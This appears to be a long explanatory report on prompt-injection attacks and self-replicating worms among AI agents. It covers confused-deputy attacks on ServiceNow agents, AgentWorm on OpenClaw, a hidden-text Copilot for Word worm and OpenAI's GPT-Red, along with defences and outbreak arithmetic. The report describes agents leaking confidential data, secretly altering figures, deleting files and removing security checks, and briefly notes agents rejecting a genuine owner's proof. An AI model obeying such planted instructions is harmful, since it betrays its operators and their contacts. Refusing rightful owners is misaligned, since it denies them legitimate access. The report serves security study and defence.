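In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not persist on the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating on a programming test is very different from emailing a contact false bank details, and these percentages are of little use for estimating how fast a worm would spread. But they suggest that a hijacked agent could lead its teammates to misbehave through its work alone, without sending them any instruction that a filter might catch.

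### The confused deputy

In computer science, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. Users could also name a file for it to write debugging information to. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

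Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using at any moment. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, since there were other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

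An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it uses its operator's access while reading a stranger's text. If it then asks an agent with more privileges for help, that agent receives the stranger's request as if it came from a trusted colleague. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request.

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni successfully tested an attack on a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which can find and recruit one another. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support requests, called tickets. Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, and to find other agents to do it if it couldn't.

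An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read tickets, so the system brought in a second agent that could edit records. By default, Now Assist agents have the rights of the person who started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The second agent copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

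ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The default settings made the attack easy because they put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them discover one another. AppOmni, which sells a product to monitor these agents, recommends that a person approve any outgoing email or change to records, and that companies keep agents with different duties on separate teams.

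Under Hardy's approach, the second agent would act only with the rights of the user whose ticket prompted the action. The copying would then have failed, because that user couldn't open the confidential ticket. With a compiler, it is clear which file name came from the user. A language model mixes the administrator's request and the user's ticket in one context window, so the software can't easily determine which one led to the next step.

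### What a signed identity proves

Better identification would stop some of these attacks. Many agents use their operator's login, so an outside service can't tell whether the person or the agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent presents an access token that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it.

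*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes two tokens. The first identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The second, which the user digitally signs, authorises that agent to act for the user within stated limits and can expire or be cancelled. A service checks both tokens before it grants access. A valid signature shows that somebody with the user's secret key approved the authorisation and that nobody has altered it since.

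Such checks would have stopped both the false Dan and the false owner on Discord if the agents' software had rejected unsigned requests for passwords or administrative access, because neither impostor had the real person's key.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to check. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one service use a person's account on another, assumes that a person is present to consent and authority passes only once, from one program to one service. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that agents break both assumptions, and that the lack of a standard format for recording delegation chains is holding back adoption by companies. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), one proposal includes a formal demonstration that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent further down the chain.

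A hijacked agent passes authentication checks even when they all work correctly. The accountant did authorise the agent to write to clients, and the message about the new bank account does come from that agent. Its software still has the right tokens and will use them to send whatever the model generates. Only the text in the agent's context window has changed, and the tokens don't record that text. DMARC has the same limitation for mail from a hijacked account. Shapira and colleagues therefore argue that prompt injection would remain possible even with an added authentication layer.

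Tokens can still reduce the damage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that choose permissions to fit the task, tie authority to a particular tool call, or keep passwords and keys with an intermediary so that the agent never sees them. If the accountant's agent had a token only for replying to one client, it couldn't write to the other 199. Cancelling a token can also stop an agent at once, as it stopped the Drift thieves. Some designs can cancel one delegation in a chain without disabling agents that have another valid authorisation. Because a delegated token names the agent, investigators can tell its actions from its operator's.

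### Are agents more gullible than people?

Varonis concludes that agents are better than people at spotting suspicious links and fake login pages but worse at judging whether a colleague would make a particular request. An employee would probably not email the company's passwords to an unfamiliar Gmail address just because the request was signed "Dan", or send a stranger nine of the company's emails to help with a deadline.

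However, neither Varonis nor the other experimenters sent the same emails to people. People do fall for requests like Dan's, and the FBI reports billions of dollars a year in losses from business email compromise. Agents also resisted many of the attempts. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused to spread a fake system update that would have told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address, even when the instructions were encoded or placed in an image. Another refused to forge an email's sender, even though the researcher repeatedly described it as a harmless exercise.

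The headline numbers aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded, while the Indiana students each received one email. Of the students whose email came from a stranger, 16% gave up their passwords. If each of 18 such emails had the same independent chance of success, 1 − 0.84¹⁸, or about 96%, of students would have given in at least once. That is close to the 94.4% of models that obeyed a user, although real students would surely have become suspicious long before the 18th email.

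Stricter rules can make gullibility matter less in software than in people, but this depends on whether the program around the model enforces them. Varonis' strict configuration included an instruction to verify identities, but this was only one more input to the model's decision, and the agent sent the passwords anyway. A rule in the surrounding program applies whatever the model decides. Varonis recommends blocking mail to addresses the agent has never corresponded with, or requiring a person to approve it. Either rule would have held back the reply to Dan's Gmail account every time, whereas an employee with the same instructions might forget them on a busy day.

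But such a rule does little to protect an operator's existing contacts, whose addresses the agent has used before. Stricter rules can also shut out real owners. The two agents that refused to believe the self-described owner rejected every other proof he offered, including a photograph. They were right to be cautious in this case, but they would have done the same to an owner who had really lost both accounts.

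None of these experiments measured how people judge messages written by a contact's agent. Shapira and colleagues came closest, in an episode they staged after the two weeks were over. A researcher again posed as an agent's owner, accused a man of planning violence and told the agent to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed its whole mailing list, and within minutes several recipients contacted the researcher to ask about the message. They were fellow participants who knew the agent, so their doubts are weak evidence of how ordinary recipients would react. Varonis warns that a hijacked agent's email to colleagues would not make them suspicious, but it didn't test this on employees. When an agent writes from its operator's account and in the operator's name, the recipient may not know that an agent is involved. In that case, the Indiana experiment, in which 72% of students trusted an email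 that seemed to come from a friend, may be a better guide to how recipients would react.

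## Early 2026: worms among always-on personal agents

Morris II could spread only when someone asked an assistant to write an email. By early 2026, many people were running agents that worked all day without waiting for a request. The best known was OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 and, according to the project's own count, had more than 40,000 active installations by April 2026.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

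An OpenClaw agent keeps its standing instructions in text files on its operator's computer. SOUL.md describes its personality and values, and AGENTS.md lists its working rules, including what to do when a session starts. The agent can edit both files, and the software loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who last changed them.

A "heartbeat" wakes the agent at regular intervals to look for work, and a scheduler starts tasks at set times. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes how these timers could amplify an attack that has already reached the agent's saved files. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as the person running it, and its main session runs outside any sandbox by default, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). In theory, injected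 text could therefore lead an agent to change its own code and switch off its security features.

Users extend their agents with skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill, and the second most downloaded one lets an agent find and add others by itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) reports.

These agents also share chat channels with strangers. OpenClaw connects to more than 50 messaging services, and its agents are in group chats with other people and other people's agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak.

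### How AgentWorm works

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentWorm for this setting and first described it in March 2026 as ClawWorm. Their attacker can post in a channel that the target agent reads, publish a skill, and run a web page, but has no access to anyone's computer and exploits no conventional software flaw.

The worm repeats a cycle of persistence, execution and propagation. An infected agent persuades a second agent to write the worm into two places in the second agent's AGENTS.md file. The entry in the start-up section makes the agent run the payload whenever a session begins. The other entry, a general rule for chat channels, makes the agent send the worm along with its ordinary replies. Any agent that reads one of those replies becomes the next target. Because the software presents AGENTS.md to the model as authoritative, the agent later follows both entries without checking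 them.

In one recorded run, an infected agent called Alice welcomed a newcomer, Bob, to a group chat and gave it set-up steps. Bob took them for a normal request, edited its file, ran the payload and reported that it had finished, all within a minute. When a third agent, Carol, said hello, Bob welcomed it with the same steps, less than two minutes after Alice's first message.

Zhang and colleagues tested three routes. An infected agent could share a link to the attacker's web page, from which the target copied the instructions. It could also recommend a malicious skill, whose set-up procedure added the worm to AGENTS.md, or type the instructions straight into a chat message. A web page or skill gave every victim an exact copy, but with a direct message the model had to reproduce the text each time. To limit mistakes, the infected agent asked the target to paste back its edited file and compared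 it with the original word by word.

After a refusal, the infected agent can keep arguing for up to eight turns, then start again, making up to three attempts in all.

The researchers combined each route with three payloads. One collected details about the computer, and another used up processing power and paid model time. The third had the agent fetch further orders from the attacker's web address, so the attacker could change the orders without infecting the agent again.

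### Results on five models

The tests used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on a private network, with five models. They included 50 trials of each combination of model, route and payload, for a total of 2,250. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm, ran the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its answer to a harmless message. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials.

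| Model | Saved the worm | Ran the payload | Passed the worm on | All three | All three at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Repeated attempts nearly doubled the attack's success rate against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and raised it by 24 percentage points against DeepSeek-V3.2. Attacks on DeepSeek and Minimax failed mostly because of badly formatted output, and few failed because the model refused.

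Kimi-K2.5 often saved the worm but then refused to run the worm's command at the next start. The refusal protects the operator's computer but not the operator's contacts. The table implies that in about 15% of the Kimi trials, and 7% to 11% of those with the other models, the agent passed the worm on without completing the payload. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an operator who looked only for damage would miss them.

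The skill route worked best, with an 82% success rate, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. On GLM-5, the other two routes each succeeded only 39% of the time, but the skill route succeeded 90% of the time. However, the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% may not account for agents that would never have fetched the skill.

Success depended partly on the payload in Zhang and colleagues' trials, although they conclude that it depended entirely on the route. The success rate was 69% when the payload collected computer details and 57% when it fetched remote instructions, a gap too large to be chance with 750 trials of each. For GLM-5 with direct messages, the rates were 62% and 16%.

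In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and no agent removed the worm from the file. On average, the agents ran the payload again at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 hops, and those that used a web page averaged 4.1. Direct messages averaged 3.0, because models changed the wording as they retyped it. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for editing the file grew vaguer. The Morris II prompt survived more hops than this, but it only had to get a model to copy text into an email, while the text in this test also had to get the next agent to rewrite its own rules.

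Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, is also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues adapted the skill-based attack to it. Its scanner, which checks skills before installation, blocked the original payloads every time but let reworded versions through. The attack then succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. The rate was lower partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when a conversation requires it.

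### Which settings stopped the worm

Many operators add written safety rules to their agents' files. Zhang and colleagues collected real examples and tested them at three levels of strictness on four of the models. General advice to be careful lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data and never as instructions brought it to 53%. With only 20 trials for each route at each level, that small difference is weak evidence that the second version works better. The strictest version also told the agent never to change its own files because of a chat message, web page or skill, but 37% of attacks still succeeded. This usually happened because the agent found the rule and the worm in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the worm's more specific steps.

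Papadopoulos and colleagues had far more success with a different warning. Their one-paragraph warning described the attack's pattern, a request to do something and then pass the request on to the next agent. It stopped the spread completely in their tests with OpenClaw-style agents. They then spent 15 rounds trying to evolve messages that would defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 messages spread beyond one hop. The warning might do worse against AgentWorm, since the two experiments used different models and attacks. However, none of the rules that Zhang and colleagues tested mentioned copying.

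OpenClaw also has controls that apply regardless of what the model outputs. Blocking or restricting shell commands stopped every payload, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because they edit files with a separate tool. No attack succeeded against OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary enclosure and discards any changes at the end of the session. The worm therefore never reached the real AGENTS.md file, but the sandbox also discards changes that the operator would have liked to keep.

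Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues analysed 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox, and only three files restricted commands. Of 36 backups of configurations that people had actually used, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a channel the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, and 82 files is a small sample of 40,000 installations. But using the controls also takes time, which is a reason to leave them off. One operator complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and loosened the setting.

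### Crossing from one kind of agent to another

All of AgentWorm's chains stayed within one product. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang released in May 2026, tested whether a worm could spread between agents built on different software. They used three open-source frameworks with Slack and Telegram channels and withheld the frameworks' names because the developers were still working on fixes.

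Zha and Wang first wrote a program that reads a framework's source code and traces which saved files end up in the model's context window. It found 31 such files that an agent could write to. Twenty-six went into the user prompt and five into the system prompt. Planted text worked better in the user prompt, perhaps because models treat text there as a direct order and because it comes last. The most useful target was the list of tasks that the agent checks at every heartbeat, since the software would add the planted text to the model's context on schedule.

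Whether the software loads a file automatically matters even more. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with the infection in SOUL.md, which is loaded automatically, infected the next agent 55% of the time. When the infection was in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent woke up but never tried to spread it.

Zha and Wang used three language models in a loop to deal with the way a message's wording decays as agents rewrite it. One model wrote a candidate message, another summarised and paraphrased it as a busy agent might, and the third judged whether the result would still persist and spread. Zha and Wang report that this helped but give no figures.

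The worm completed three hops within each framework and three along a chain that crossed frameworks, with no human action after the first message. It also gained privileges when an infected agent that could only handle files and messages passed it to one that could run any command, which then carried out the attacker's instructions.

These results show that a cross-platform worm is possible but not how often one would work. Zha and Wang report 100% success with the two small, older models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran.

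In the permission tests, the worm persisted but couldn't spread when messaging was switched off. It could still spread without file writing, though it didn't persist. The second result qualifies the sandbox's perfect score against AgentWorm, because a worm that reaches new agents before a session ends depends less on surviving that session.

Zha and Wang's defence, called RTW-A, targets a sequence of three events:

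tainted text written to a file → the model reads that file → the model takes a high-risk action

The surrounding program keeps a label on every file that an outsider may have influenced, and does not show those files to a model that can still take high-risk actions. It locks the files that define the agent's identity and rules. The model's notes go into a waiting area, and only short, structured entries can move from there into trusted memory. Once the model has read anything from outside, the program blocks it from sending messages, running commands or changing settings until its context is reset or an outside check clears it.

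Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the program enforces these rules without exception and never loses a label. In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They have not published how much the defence slows an agent down.

The last rule would heavily restrict an agent that handles mail. The accountant's agent reads messages from outsiders every morning, so it could not answer any of them without a check. The design lets a person approve a blocked action, but then the proof no longer applies, because the person may approve the wrong message.

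### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If an agent meets k others in each cycle of interactions, and an attack on any one of them succeeds with probability s, each infected agent adds k × s new infections per cycle while infections are rare. With k = 5, that is 4.2 new infections at the 84% success rate for Minimax-M2.5 and 2 at the 40% rate for Kimi-K2.5.

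Operators also clean up some infected agents, which can then catch the worm again. If γ is the share cleaned per cycle and N the total number of agents, the number infected settles at

I* = N(1 − g/b), where b = ln(1 + ks) and g = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms turn rates per cycle into continuous ones. If operators clean 5% of infections per cycle, g is 0.051. For Minimax, b is ln 5.2, or 1.65, so 97% of agents end up infected. For Kimi, 95% do. If operators clean half of infections per cycle, the infected shares fall to 58% and 37%.

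The worm dies out when b is smaller than g, so that the formula no longer gives a positive number. That means ln(1 + ks) < −ln(1 − γ), which simplifies to

ks < γ/(1 − γ)

Counting infected agents gives the same condition. One infected agent becomes 1 + ks by the end of a cycle, and operators then clean a share γ of them, leaving (1 + ks)(1 − γ). The outbreak shrinks if this number is less than one. The threshold for ks is therefore γ/(1 − γ), which is about 0.053 when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle and 1 when they clean 50%.

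Zhang and colleagues label the 4.2 a reproduction number, but it counts new victims in a single cycle, not over the whole infection. If 5% of infected agents are cleaned each cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so a worm can keep going even when each infected agent adds far less than one new victim per cycle.

The table gives the number of other agents that each agent must meet per cycle for the worm to survive.

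| Success rate per meeting | 5% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 22% (Kimi-K2.5, first attempt only) | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| 2% (Gray Swan's figure for Claude Opus 5) | 2.6 | 50 |

On these assumptions, even a success rate of 2% would sustain an outbreak among agents that meet five others per cycle, if their operators were slow to clean up.

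### What the model leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' value of five for k is a guess, which they call conservative, and they didn't measure how many other agents a typical agent meets. An agent in a busy group chat may meet dozens, while one that talks only to its operator meets none. The model also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so the seven or eight cycles that a Minimax outbreak would need could take an hour or several weeks. Zha and Wang expect infection to spread within minutes where heartbeats are frequent.

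The model also assumes that agents mix evenly, so an infected agent keeps finding new targets until few are left. Most real agents probably deal with the same contacts repeatedly. An agent that talks to only five others can infect at most five, or four if one of them infected it, however long it stays infected. In that case, infections lasting 20 cycles on average are much less dangerous than the formula suggests.

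The success rates allow for up to three attempts of eight turns each within a single meeting. If each meeting allowed only one attempt, Kimi's ks would fall from 2 to 1.1. A stranger's agent may not get 24 turns to argue, especially if a person in the channel notices one agent pressing another to change its settings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human observers and other message traffic would slow a real outbreak.

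The success rate understates how well the worm spread because it counts only agents that ran the payload, and the asymptomatic carriers also passed it on. Counting every agent that did so raises Kimi's ks to 5 × 0.55, or 2.75.

The choice of models may matter most. None of the five was a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested several such models, using pairs of OpenClaw-style agents that exchanged messages and then lost all memory except their files. The payloads ranged from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers planted the instructions in its SOUL.md file, it deleted them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted well, though less so when its SOUL.md file was blank. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so more capable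 models weren't reliably more resistant.

Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections in a simulated marketplace. But in the larger networks studied in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), even GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread between agents.

Immune agents slow a worm because its attempts to infect them fail. If only a share v of agents run on a susceptible model, and operators clean a share γ of infections per cycle, the worm dies out when k × s × v is below γ/(1 − γ). With k = 5 and s = 0.84, it dies out if fewer than 24% of agents are susceptible and operators clean half of all infections per cycle. If they clean only 5%, the susceptible share must be below 1.3%. Better models at some companies would therefore not end an outbreak among everyone else's agents unless operators also cleaned up infections quickly.

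### Looking for worms in the wild

Moltbook is the obvious place to look for worms because strangers' agents read one another's posts there all day. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign for a digital token, which halved the number, and picked out about 35,000 posts containing phrases typical of prompt injections or requests to repost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, from some 400 accounts, as attempts to start something like a worm. The researchers then looked for later posts that shared links, distinctive words or whole passages with those attempts.

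They found several attempted worms but no clear success. The most prominent was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum, append the invitation's full text to all their future posts and save this rule in memory. Some agents complied. But seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals produced most of the traffic. The other posts stopped soon after theirs did, so the infection had spread at most one hop from those accounts.

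A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer. Its posts invited agents to run an installation command that overwrote their SOUL.md and memory files. But outside the main account, agents wrote fewer than ten posts that included the command, and some of the interest in the religion may have come from human operators who had read about it.

The search could have missed a worm with subtler wording, or one that spread through private messages. But its result is consistent with a laboratory test. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook and found that the methods that had worked in private conversations failed there. Agents trusted public posts less, unrelated posts diluted the message, and reposts weakened it further. Only a hybrid method had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. It persuaded agents to run an installation script, which then rewrote their SOUL.md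 files directly.

Shapira and colleagues saw a single hop between agents in their live test, when one agent shared the link to a researcher's editable "constitution" with another agent without being asked.

Prompt injections that don't copy themselves are already common on the web. Google found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The security firm Forcepoint found some that tried to make agents send payments. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint noticed the same templates on several sites. Google's scan left out social media, where a worm among agents would be most likely to show up. TechRadar doesn't mention the malicious AGENTS.md file found on a customer's computer in October spreading to other agents.

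Some reports of "AI worms" concern worms that break into devices without having to persuade another agent. The June 2026 worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a language model to break into computers through software flaws, and it took over 73.8% of a test network in seven days, according to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. The worm in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) would move between poorly secured household devices.

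### The forecast of a mail worm

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (18 August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler predicted that the first big AI hack could be a worm that spreads through email and text messages. In this scenario, attackers have spent months or years collecting addresses and are waiting until enough people have AI reading their messages, which Miessler expects in late 2026 or early 2027. By then, unrestricted open models would be as capable as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The attackers prepare injections that work on both open models and the leading laboratories' models. Each victim's AI sends private data to the attackers, then forwards the injection to the victim's contacts.

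Each step of this has worked on its own, either in a laboratory or in a test on a commercial product. The date hasn't yet passed. Miessler worries most that attackers' models are improving faster than defences.

One weakness is that attackers with such a long list of addresses have less need for a worm, since they could send the injection to everyone on the list themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise argue that flooding Moltbook with automated posts would be easier than getting agents to repost. A worm would still let the attackers use a trusted sender's name and reach people who were not on the list.

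Email also gives a worm fewer chances to spread than a group chat. The worm has to rely mostly on its first message to compromise an assistant, and many assistants ask for approval before they send anything. Companies that run assistants on their own servers can also fix all of them at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. OpenClaw can't be fixed this way because each operator runs a separate copy.

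Miessler also describes an attack in which thieves use stolen passwords for months without anyone noticing. That would suit a small, targeted operation better than a worm, which has to keep sending mail to spread.

Suppose a mail worm writes once to each of a victim's 200 contacts and infects 2% of the agents that read it. It grows only if more than one contact in four has an agent that reads mail and sends it without asking for approval, since 200 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 1. At the 40% rate that AgentWorm achieved against the most resistant model it was tested on, the threshold would fall to one contact in 80. The forecast therefore depends largely on whether attackers can find wording that succeeds against a widely used product far more than 2% of the time, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did against one email assistant.

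## Later 2026: self-copying instructions in mainstream products, and the defences tried

Miessler's forecast assumes that self-copying instructions will work in products that millions of people use. Two findings from the second half of 2026 make this more plausible. One worm travels in Microsoft Word documents, and OpenAI found that its own models sometimes copy an injection into the emails and files they write.

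### A worm in Word documents

On 28 July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. It begins with a document containing instructions in small white text on a white background, so a human reader doesn't see them. Word strips out the formatting before passing the text to the model, so Copilot still reads the instructions. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the user may attach the document as source material for a new draft, or Copilot may find it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store.

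Måløy's hidden prompt had two parts. The payload made Copilot halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. The replication instruction made it copy the prompt into the new report, again in white text, supposedly to track sources and improve readability. Copilot didn't tell the user about either change. The new report could then infect any document people drafted from it, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* notes that the prompt kept spreading after the original file was gone.

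Melissa also travelled in Word documents, but it needed a macro. This worm consists only of text and, unlike Melissa, can't send itself to anyone. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that each hop requires another person to draft or edit with Copilot while the infected file is in the model's context window. The person then passes the result on as part of normal work. If the accountant drafts a client's annual report from an infected document, the accountant will email the report to the client personally, so limits on what an agent may send won't help. Correcting the halved figures would still leave the hidden text in place.

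The worm's reproduction number is the number of later Copilot drafts that use an infected document, multiplied by the share of those drafts in which the prompt works. Many documents are never used to draft another, but a company may reuse a template for years. An infected document used in ten later drafts would sustain the worm if the prompt worked in just over 10% of them. Måløy withheld the prompt's exact wording for safety, which makes it hard for others to measure how often it works.

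The programmer Simon Willison, who has blogged about prompt injection for years, wrote that this was the first hidden text he had seen that copied itself by design (Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*). Morris II had copied itself two years earlier, but in an assistant its researchers had built.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March, 144 days before publishing it. In early April Microsoft released a reworked editing feature that blocked his original wording, but he got past it with different wording the same week. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had reproduced the attack using GPT-5.6, the newest model then available. He gave Microsoft two more weeks, but the attack still worked when he published it.

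Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" but gave no date for a complete fix. Måløy, quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), says each fix blocked the particular texts he had reported but not the method by which they spread. The two accounts are compatible if by "findings" Microsoft means only those texts.

Måløy doubts that a better detector would solve the problem. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". A second model watching the first would have the same weakness. This is a good argument about recognising hostile meaning, but an ordinary program can recognise white text on a white background without understanding it. Word could remove such text before Copilot reads the document, or show it to the user. An attacker could respond by putting the instructions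 in black text in an appendix that few people would read. The worm might then survive, but a careful reader would have a chance of finding the instructions.

### Injections that OpenAI's models copied

OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* on 25 September 2026, about three months after it discovered the injections using GPT-Red, a language model it trains to attack its other models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI added a requirement to GPT-Red's usual goals that the injection make the target model repeat it where others could read it, such as in an outgoing email.

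In the mail case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and, for an invented administrative reason, to quote the whole message in the reply. The assistant followed both. Replying in Spanish is harmless and served only to show that the attack had worked. The quotation is more troubling because many mail programs quote the message being answered, so a detector that looks for copied text, as Virtual Donkey does, would have to ignore quotations or flag a lot of normal mail. However, the reply goes back to where the injection came from, so it reaches someone new only if other people are copied in or someone forwards it.

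In the file case, the user asked the model to make a spreadsheet from a set of data without asking any questions. A fake system warning in the data led the model to delete a folder of reports and then write the attack into a file. Another injection imitated the summary that agent software makes when the context window fills up, and the agent removed a security scan from a software build script. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, adds that some injections spread through code comments, which other coding agents might later read.

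The Slack attack was more gradual. The first message gave the agent a reason to read other messages but contained no forbidden order. Those other messages held further parts of the instructions, and each step seemed related to the one before. By the end, the agent had abandoned the user's task, sent messages to recipients named by the attacker and reposted the injection.

The mail and file attacks worked on internal research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, also found the Slack attack, so an attacker may not need a specially trained model like GPT-Red.

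All the tools were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effects outside its training and tests. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, also stresses that each published example shows one agent copying the injection rather than a chain of agents infecting one another. The examples therefore give no reproduction number. Zhang and colleagues had already followed AgentWorm through several hops, though on models from other companies. OpenAI's contribution was to show that an automated attacker could find self-copying injections for a leading laboratory's models once copying was its goal.

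### Training models against attacks

OpenAI has now made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals, so that future models will be exposed to such injections before release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn together in simulated tasks. GPT-Red controls one part of each task, such as the body of an email or a file, and is rewarded if it makes a defender misbehave. The defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing the user's task. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

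GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A criminal could likewise practise on a simulated mail agent before attacking a real one.

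Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but their success rate fell below 10%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

In the accountant's case, training makes the agent less likely to obey the supplier's email. But the 0.05% figure is for direct injections, and the supplier's email is an indirect one. OpenAI hasn't given a failure rate for email. For indirect injections, it reports only that accuracy exceeded 97% on several tests involving browsing and developer tools, so up to 3% of cases may have failed. The earlier calculation assumed the agent would obey 2% of the time, which gave an expected 0.18 harmed clients. A rate of 0.05% would lower this to 0.0045, while 3% would raise it to 0.27.

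The 0.05% also measures resistance to the attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against. Måløy reproduced the Word attack with GPT-5.6 by 15 July, the day OpenAI published its results. His attack targeted Copilot, which adds its own software and instructions, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, but it does show that the figure is little help in predicting how a different product will withstand a patient human attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defences.

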